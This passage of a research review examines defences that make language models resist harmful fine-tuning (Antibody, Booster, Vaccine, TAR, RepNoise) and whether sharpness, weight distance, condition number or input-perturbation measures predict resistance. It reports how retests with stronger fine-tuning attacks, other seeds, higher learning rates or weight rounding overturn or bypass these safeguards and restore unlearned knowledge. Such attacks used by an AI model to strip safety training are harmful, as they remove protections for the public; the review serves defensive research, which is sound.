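As explained earlier, Antibody measures the sharpness of the harmful loss as its current value minus its lowest value within distance ρ, which it estimates with a single step down the gradient. In Booster's notation, this gives

L_sharp(w) ≈ L_harm(w) − L_harm(w − ρu)

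which is Booster's bracket with α renamed ρ. With a constant coefficient, Antibody's flatness update is therefore the same as Booster's, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The two methods began from different ideas, since Booster simulates an attack step and Antibody looks for a flat region, but they arrive at the same calculation.

Antibody differs by adjusting the coefficient at every step. Let r be the gradient of the refusal loss and s the gradient of L_sharp. Antibody looks for the update closest to r that still reduces sharpness by a required amount. With the setting used in the experiments, the coefficient is

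λ = max(0, ξ − r·s / ‖s‖²)

where ξ is a constant. If learning to refuse already flattens the harmful loss, then r·s is positive and the coefficient shrinks. If the two goals conflict, it grows. When r and s are perpendicular, the coefficient is just ξ. Nguyen and colleagues set ξ to 5 and ρ to 0.1, which are also Booster's default values for λ and α, so the two methods should often take nearly identical steps.

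The second stage runs during fine-tuning on the customer's data. For each example, Antibody compares the probability the model assigns to the supplied answer with the probability it assigns to a standard refusal. Examples where the refusal is more likely get a smaller weight in the update. This only works if the company runs the fine-tuning itself, because someone who downloads the weights would leave this stage out.

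Nguyen and colleagues added the parts of Antibody one at a time. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for about 1,250 steps on 1,000 examples, 80% of them maths problems and 20% harmful.

| Defence | Harm score (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| With flatness term | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| With flatness term and reweighting | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Full Antibody | 1.2 | 15.1 |

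The flatness term removed just under half of the harm that the full method removed. So the headline figure of 1.2% is little guide to what flatness could do for a model with public weights, for which the relevant figure is 13.0%. That figure is worse than the 9.1% that Booster scored in the same setting. This is surprising, because in a separate comparison in the paper, the adaptive coefficient lowered Booster's harm score on news topics from 15.9% to 9.0%.

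The last part of Antibody flattens the loss in another way. It takes a simulated attack step on the harmful loss and trains the model to refuse at the resulting weights, so the refusal loss should stay low along the start of the attacker's path. Nguyen and colleagues also added this term to Booster, without any reweighting, to isolate its effect.

| Fine-tuning examples | Booster (%) | Booster with refusal term (%) |
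|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 1,500 | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| 2,000 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| 2,500 | 44.5 | 48.5 |

The term helped against medium-length attacks but not against the longest ones, where the harm score was a few points higher with it than without it. This fits the earlier point that a long attack moves the model out of the small region such a defence trains on. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them.

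The paper's direct evidence about flatness is a plot of gradient lengths for individual examples, taken just before fine-tuning starts. After Antibody's safety training, gradients on harmful examples were shorter than in the ordinary model and shorter than those on harmless examples, so the training reduced the slope as intended. But the plot has no summary numbers, leaves out Booster, and covers only the start of the attack. It can't show whether models with shorter harmful gradients resist the attack longer, or how soon the gradients grow back. Nguyen and colleagues point out that small harmful gradients can add up over many updates, which is one reason they added the reweighting.

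Antibody also argues that training on refusals keeps the harmful loss high while the other term flattens it. Booster's measurements cast doubt on this, because a nearly identical objective left the harmful loss low, at 1.736. Antibody's harmful loss may be just as low, but the paper doesn't report its value at release.

The full Antibody method kept its harm score under 10% when the fine-tuning ran for 100 passes instead of 20, while Booster's rose a lot. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the default, Antibody began to fail too. A company that sells fine-tuning can avoid this by capping the learning rate, which a developer who publishes the weights has no way to do.

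### Safer answers or more refusals?

A harm score counts flagged answers, so it can fall because the model refuses more often or because it gives vaguer and less useful answers when it complies. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, measured the two effects separately. They combined Vaccine's disturbed activations with Booster's gradient term to make VaccineBooster, and compared it with each part alone.

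They gave Llama-2-7B three passes of safety training and then attacked it with one pass over 500 harmful examples. Before the attack, all three versions refused all ten test requests. The table's moderation score is OpenAI's automated rating, from 0 to 1, of how harmful the answers were after the attack.

| Version | Refusals after attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine part only | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
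| Booster part only | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |

Akram and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which disturbing the activations mainly makes the content safer and the gradient term mainly preserves refusals. They call it only an observed pattern, because each version was trained once and tested on ten requests. The difference between five refusals and two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). When they retrained VaccineBooster with the same settings, it refused four requests instead of two.

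The "Booster only" model was probably close to a model with ordinary safety training. The main comparison used a Booster coefficient λ of 0.001, while the default is 5, and in Booster's own tests even values of 0.1 and 1 hardly changed the harm score. The "Booster only" model's five refusals could therefore be roughly what an undefended model would have kept, but the study has no undefended model to compare it with.

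The evidence is slightly better for the activation part. When Akram and colleagues raised its radius from 0.5 to 4, the moderation score fell from 0.340 to 0.221, while the number of refusals was four at both radii. That would be a case of flatness training making answers safer without increasing refusals. But nearly all of the fall came from the run at the largest radius, and they didn't test whether that model was still useful. In the original Vaccine experiments, large radii lowered accuracy, so the answers may have become safer partly because they became worse. Akram and colleagues also don't report flatness for any of their models.

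As a third measure of harm, Akram and colleagues counted words such as "illegal" and "harm" in the answers. This count is misleading because refusals often contain those words. By this measure, VaccineBooster and the Booster-only version became less harmful after the attack because they refused less. The researchers explain this flaw and rely on the moderation score instead.

### Retests with stronger attacks

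Vaccine, Booster and Antibody were all first tested against attacks with fixed settings. Two earlier defences, RepNoise and TAR, show why that matters. Both try to slow harmful training, though neither is a flatness method in the narrow sense. RepNoise scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful text. TAR simulates attacks during training, as Booster does, but it trains for a high harmful loss after the simulated attack, whereas Booster only penalises the drop in that loss. When Huang and colleagues tried a term like TAR's, the harmful loss exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

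*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in its evaluation. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, also reported strong results, but its appendix shows that they varied with the random seed. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, RepNoise resisted three passes over the harmful data with one seed but failed within one pass with another.

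Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on both defences. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. If such details can decide whether a defence works, neither sharpness nor any other property of the released weights can predict the outcome without information about the attack.

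TamperBench includes the broadest retest of the flatness defences. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences with the settings recommended in the original papers and applied them to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then attacked each defended model, searching for the most damaging settings in the same way as in their main tests.

Booster made almost no difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, its average harmfulness over the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. A version of TAR released by its developers did somewhat better, cutting worst-case harmfulness by 0.12. But the model it protected was already damaged, with a general-knowledge score before any attack of only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the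 undefended model.

TamperBench didn't include Vaccine, but it did include *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), a later variant that saves memory by storing disturbances for only some layers instead of all of them. This variant cut the Llama models' general-knowledge scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.1. Even so, their average harmfulness after malicious attacks was at least 0.70.

Hossain and colleagues then tested whether Booster and TAR would do better against the kind of attack they were designed for. They limited the attack to 64 steps with 2% harmful data and tuned each defence's settings against it. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B both reached a harmfulness of 0.56. With Booster, Qwen3-8B reached only 0.07 and Llama-3-8B reached 0.41. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22. When they attacked the same defended models at full strength, harmfulness was at least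 0.82 in every case.

These results are compatible with Booster's own. A defence that doubles the amount of harmful training a model can withstand will look excellent if the attack stops just after an undefended model would have broken, but useless if the attack continues well past that point. People who download a model can train it for as long as they like, but a company that limits how much its customers can fine-tune could still find a doubling useful.

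TamperBench doesn't report whether the defended models were flatter. Booster protected Qwen3-8B from the weak attack far better than it protected Llama-3-8B, possibly because it flattened Qwen's harmful loss more. Measuring the harmful gradient in both models before the attack would test this with little compute.

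## Do other measurements predict resistance better than sharpness?

Other measurements may predict resistance better than sharpness does, but no study has compared one with sharpness on the same set of models. The best evidence is for two measurements: how far unlearning moved the model's weights, and how easily a small change to the input brings back what the model forgot. The evidence for both comes from image models.

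### The starting value

The simplest way to predict resistance is to measure how safe the model is before the attack. If sharpness doesn't predict resistance better than that, there is little reason to measure it. In the one-weight example at the beginning, the attack took longer when the harmful loss started higher.

Among defended models, starting accuracy predicts resistance poorly. In the relearning tests in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, by Rosati and colleagues, the nine treated models started with between 20.4% and 33.7% on the biology exam, where guessing gives 25%. Kendall's rank correlation between starting accuracy and steps to break is 0.17 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.25 at 3 × 10⁻⁵. With nine models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, and both have the wrong sign, because models with lower starting scores tended to break slightly sooner. The model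 with filtered pretraining data started at 40.8%, the highest of the defended models, and lasted longest at the higher learning rate. Starting accuracy does distinguish the undefended model, which started at 48.2% and broke first.

Some of the spread among the nine models could be chance, because the test has 255 questions and a score near 25% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The harmful loss is a finer measure, because it still separates models that all score badly on the test. But ranking by this loss gives the wrong order for Booster, which started with a much lower harmful loss than ordinary safety training but resisted harmful fine-tuning for longer.

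The harm score at release is no better a predictor. In the BECON paper, Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's harm score before fine-tuning was 0.8% with ordinary safety training and 0.7% with BECON, a difference well within the variation between runs. After fine-tuning on maths problems mixed with harmful data, the scores rose to 23.9% and 3.7%. VISAGE correctly ranked BECON (31.8) above Booster (18.8), and BECON had the lower harm score in eight of nine comparisons after fine-tuning, but this is again a single pair of defences.

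Randomness may limit how well any measurement can predict resistance. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated one attack on RepNoise with three random seeds, the harm scores were 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9%. The scores for BECON varied less, at 27.5%, 24.6% and 24.6%. If the seeds affected only the attack, no measurement of the released RepNoise model could have predicted which score a given run would produce.

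### Weight spectra and gradients

Every weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the full list is its spectrum. A developer can compute the spectrum from the weights alone, with no harmful data and no simulated attack. Rosati and colleagues prove that large singular values can force the loss to be sharp. Parts of the Hessian are products of three matrices A, B and C, where B is one of the model's weight matrices, and the largest singular value of the Hessian is at least

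σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and the angles measure how well the three matrices line up. If they line up badly, the cosines are close to zero and the bound is weak.

The spectra could not be used to rank existing defences because they barely differed from the base model's. No singular value was much above 15, yet TAR resisted harmful fine-tuning about three times as long as RMU at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Reparametrization can also change the spectra without changing the model's answers, and SpecDef uses it to enlarge singular values enormously.

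Gradients at the start of the attack also predict resistance poorly, since they were often larger in the defended models than in the base model. A high starting loss could explain this. In the one-weight example used earlier for the Fisher matrix, the slope of the loss on an answer has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The slope is therefore steepest when p is very low, which is also when the loss is high.

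Resistance was instead associated with the small gradient on the plateau that RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff reached later in the attack. Rosati and colleagues suggest that the plateau arises because the defences flatten the loss only along the directions that the harmful data uses. For example, suppose training signals pass backwards to earlier layers through a matrix with singular values of 10 and 0.1. A signal along the strong direction arrives a hundred times stronger than an equal signal along the weak one. A defence that turned the harmful signal from the strong direction to the weak one would make the harmful loss much flatter with respect to the earlier layers' weights, without changing either singular value, and harmless data could still use the strong direction.

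The earlier results with mildly raised curvature and with AdaHessian fit this account, and Sophia broke several defences quickly too. But raising the learning rate also removed most of the resistance, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Rosati and colleagues also considered whether the defences make gradients noisy instead of small. If so, computing each update from more examples should weaken the defences. Using more examples made little difference for most methods. The exception was the model with filtered pretraining data. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the usual attack brought this model only to 47.6% after 510 steps, but with more examples per update the model passed 60% in around 200 steps. Each of those steps used far more data, however, so the extra data may have mattered more than the reduction in noise.

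The results with Muon are harder to explain. At its highest learning rate, Muon broke the undefended model in 190 steps on average, but it took 410 for RepNoise and 633 for RMU, and it had not broken NPO or GradDiff after 765. Rosati and colleagues take this as a sign that the defences don't rely on poor conditioning (a mixture of very steep and very flat directions), which Muon handles well. But their explanation seems to need poor conditioning, because without steep directions the attacker could cross the flat region by raising the learning rate. Muon also makes its update roughly equal in every direction of a weight matrix, so it should amplify a signal that the matrix has weakened.

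This evidence usefully compares several defences, but it comes from plots of training runs and includes no correlation or direct measurement of curvature along the attack. The late gradients are also available only after running the attack, and rescaling the weights changes them, as it does the spectra.

### How far unlearning moved the weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested distance more directly in *From Dormant to Deleted*, which compares a dozen unlearning methods on small image classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and then made it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The networks are small enough that the researchers could also retrain one from scratch without those pictures, which shows what complete forgetting looks like.

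The retrained network recognised slightly under half of the forgotten pictures, since it could still generalise from other aeroplanes. Several unlearned networks scored about the same. The researchers then fine-tuned each network for ten passes over the retained pictures, adding none, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones, and tested it on forgotten pictures they had left out. When they added none, the retrained network's score hardly changed, but some of the unlearned networks rose to nearly 100% because their weights still held the information.

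Siddiqui and colleagues then looked for properties that separated the durable methods from the others. Methods that moved the weights further from the original, measured by Euclidean distance, generally resisted relearning better. The researchers also tested linear mode connectivity, which means that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. A drop in accuracy along that line is a barrier, as in the tests by Cheng and Amiri. The retrained network and the more durable methods had a barrier, while the least durable methods did not.

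Siddiqui and colleagues also tried to increase the distance and the barrier deliberately, which gives stronger evidence than comparing existing methods. One new method pushes the weights away from the original while keeping the loss on the retained pictures low. Another adds random noise to every weight and then retrains on the retained pictures. Both moved the weights a long way and were much more durable than earlier methods. A third method, which raises the loss halfway between the original and unlearned networks, produced the largest barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and it was less durable than the other two. They conclude that distance predicts durability more reliably than the barrier does.

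Distance may still not be the cause, because noise large enough to move the weights far also damages what the network memorised, and retraining on the retained pictures repairs only part of that damage. The most durable networks also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and it measures accuracy after a fixed attack at one learning rate rather than how many steps an attack needs to succeed. However, the pattern of relearning was similar on other image datasets and a larger network.

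Reparametrization can change both the distance between two models and the barrier between them without changing how either model behaves. In the a × b example, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 apart but give the same output. Halfway between them, at (5.5, 0.55), the output is 3.0 instead of 1, so there is a barrier. A developer could therefore increase both measurements without removing any knowledge. One of the dozen methods begins by halving every weight, but halving the weights just before a normalisation layer has no effect on the output, so some of the distance measured for that method may not reflect any change in behaviour. A better measure would be the shortest distance between any equivalent versions of the two models, but that is much harder to compute.

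It is also unclear whether distance matters as much in language models, and Rosati and colleagues doubt that a defender can increase it much there. But other researchers have restored unlearned knowledge in language models just by rounding the weights to fewer digits. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest this works because unlearning moves each weight of a large model so little, though rounding did not restore the forgotten pictures in their own networks. Researchers could easily test whether distance predicts resistance in language models, because developers often publish both the original and the unlearned weights.

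### The condition number

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a protected model as one with a large condition number κ (the largest curvature divided by the smallest) for the harmful task and no increase in κ for the original task. Its theory covers linear probing, a limited attack in which the attacker freezes the model's features (the numbers it computes from each input) and trains only a new linear classifier on top.

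With a squared loss and a linear feature extractor θ, the Hessian for this attack is, up to a constant,

H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

and X contains the harmful inputs, one per row. If K is the identity matrix and θ stretches one input direction by 10 and another by 0.1, the curvatures are 100 and 0.01 and κ is 10,000. The formula also shows a limit to this kind of protection. If the harmful and harmless inputs vary most in the same directions, changing θ can't raise κ for one and lower it for the other. The labels don't appear in H at all, so κ is the same for a harmful and a harmless task that use the same inputs.

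Zheng and colleagues tested whether a larger κ slowed the attack, using the best step size at every step so that a poorly chosen learning rate could not explain a slowdown. On a house-price dataset, their method raised the κ of the harmful task about 19-fold and cut the κ of the original task to about a twentieth of its previous value. Training became slower on the harmful task and faster on the original one.

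The relationship was weaker in larger image models. The table shows how much four methods changed κ for recognising car models, which stood in for a harmful task. A value of 1 means no change from the original network.

| Method | ResNet18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the harmful κ only | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| Full method | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| Optimise both κ values directly | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Simulate an attack | 0.9 | 1.4 |

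Zheng and colleagues report that the attack made the slowest progress against their full method on both networks. That method also had the highest κ on ResNet18, but another method had a higher κ on the vision transformer. One reason for the mismatch may be that the κ estimate averages over groups of 100 images. ResNet18 has 512 features, so 100 images can't reveal the curvature in every direction. Progress also depends on how useful the features are for recognising cars, which κ doesn't measure.

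There is less evidence for language models. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted this method to Llama-2-7B, harm scores after fine-tuning were 38.6%, 38.0% and 27.8% on three tasks, all slightly worse than with ordinary safety training. But the condition-number term in their own method, used alone, lowered the harm score in all 12 combinations of four models and three tasks. On Qwen2-7B with film reviews, for example, the score fell from 33.9% to 7.3%. That term works by changing squared gradient lengths, however, so the improvement is weak evidence about κ itself. Nobody has measured κ in a set of defended language models and compared it with steps to break.

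Some methods change κ and distance together. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) raises the condition number of the weights by repeatedly mixing them with random starting weights. This closely resembles adding noise and retraining, so if the resulting model resisted fine-tuning for longer, either κ or distance could explain it.

In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrain only 70% of a model's weights and keep secret which ones. They assume that the loss is flat along the trained weights and curved along the others. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a small language model pretrained this way, it reached 76.0% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 83.1% after normal pretraining. They don't measure the curvature, so something other than uneven curvature could explain the lower accuracy.

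Multiplying the whole loss by a constant greater than 1 raises raw sharpness, even though a lower learning rate cancels the change. κ is better in this respect because it is a ratio, so the constant doesn't affect it. But κ still changes under reparametrization. Suppose a model has two separate outputs, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, and all four weights are 1. Ignoring the two directions with no curvature, both curvatures are 2 and κ is 1. Changing the first pair of weights to (10, 0.1) leaves the outputs the same but raises κ to about 50. An attacker can also reparametrize to lower κ. In linear probing, for example, rescaling the features so that they vary equally in every direction brings κ back to 1, and this loses no information if θ is invertible.

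### Protection that does not last

Even an accurate measurement of κ describes only the loss near the released weights. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* argues that protection based on κ may not persist during training. It proposes a trap instead, meaning a minimum where harmful training settles before the model learns the harmful task. The defence simulates several steps of harmful training and penalises drops in the harmful loss that are larger than the local geometry predicts. If this works, measurements at release should become more informative for that model, because the penalty discourages sudden drops later in training.

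The paper also introduces Relative Fine-Tuning Deviation to test whether protection lasts. This measures the outcome of fine-tuning, so it can help evaluate a predictor but not make the prediction. The paper reports that its method beats defences based only on curvature.

Sarker, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, make a similar objection to defences that shape the local geometry or simulate short attacks, because real users may train for thousands of steps. They try to make harmful training contractive, meaning each step brings nearby training paths closer together. If the paths meet where the harmful loss is still high, further training achieves little. For gradient descent with learning rate η on a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance between two paths by |1 −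 ηλ|, so contraction needs some positive curvature and cannot occur on a completely flat plateau.

Rosati and colleagues doubt that trapping an attacker in a high-loss minimum is practical. Theory suggests that such minima are rare in deep networks, finding them may be computationally intractable, and training with added noise can escape them. Rescaling the weights can't remove a minimum, but it can change its width and therefore how large a step the attacker needs to escape.

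*CTRAP* (2025) uses a different kind of trap, in which harmful fine-tuning gradually destroys the model's general language ability until it produces only fixed, meaningless text. The sharpness of the harmful loss wouldn't predict when this will happen, because the collapse affects a different ability. A forecast for such a model would need to include both the number of steps until it becomes harmful and the number until it becomes useless.

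### Small changes to the input

The clearest test comparing a predictor with the starting value changes the input instead of the weights. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. These models can memorise training images, so developers may need to make a model forget individual ones. Kim and colleagues made a model forget up to 300 face photographs, one after another, and found that later deletions sometimes brought back an image the model had already forgotten.

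For each forgotten image, they measured how well the model could remove noise from it, then searched for a slightly altered version on which the model did better. Let L(0) be the loss on the original image and L(δ) the lowest loss they found with every pixel changed by no more than a small amount. Their score, recovery accessibility, is essentially

(L(0) − L(δ)) / L(0)

A high score means that the model has forgotten the exact image but still performs well on a very similar one. The score resembles the sharpness of the harmful loss in Antibody, except that it involves changes to the input rather than the weights.

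They kept only images the model had forgotten and followed each one through the next 30 deletions. The table compares accessibility just after deletion with the highest similarity the model's output later reached to the forgotten image. The third column removes the effect of the starting similarity, measured just after deletion. The last column gives the probability that an image that came back had a higher accessibility score than one that didn't, where 50% is no better than guessing.

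| Unlearning method | Rank correlation | Allowing for starting value | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.53 | 0.53 | 74% |
| ReTrack | 0.44 | 0.38 | 75% |
| SISS | 0.45 | 0.23 | 71% |
| FU | 0.36 | 0.35 | 67% |

The score therefore adds information beyond the starting value for all four methods, although the correlation for SISS falls by about half. The correlations are moderate, so the score can be used to identify images that may need more attention, but not to guarantee that any particular image will stay forgotten.

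All of these correlations compare images within one method, so they don't show whether accessibility can rank different methods. The starting value can't, because after 300 deletions the rank correlation between average starting similarity and the share of images that came back was only 0.07 across the six methods in the main comparison. EraseDiff had the lowest starting similarity, 0.19, but 54% of its forgotten images came back. SISS had a starting similarity of 0.29, and 8% of its images came back.

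Kim and colleagues also trained against the altered images. Adding this to SISS cut the share of images that came back from 7.9% to 3.1%. That supports the idea that accessible neighbours help images return, though the new method may simply remove them more thoroughly. The only later training was more unlearning, so the experiment doesn't test a deliberate attack.

Accessibility depends only on what the model computes, so rewriting the weights without changing that computation can't affect it. Of the other measurements tested here as predictors, only the starting value has this property. Accessibility is therefore more useful to a developer worried about the best available attack than to one who wants to predict the result of fine-tuning with a particular optimiser and learning rate.

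A similar measure for language models would be how far the harmful loss falls when the prompt changes slightly. One hint that this might predict resistance is that Fan and colleagues' adversarial prompts worked on the NPO model but not on the more durable SAM version. That is only one pair of models, but researchers could repeat the test on the many unlearned models already public.
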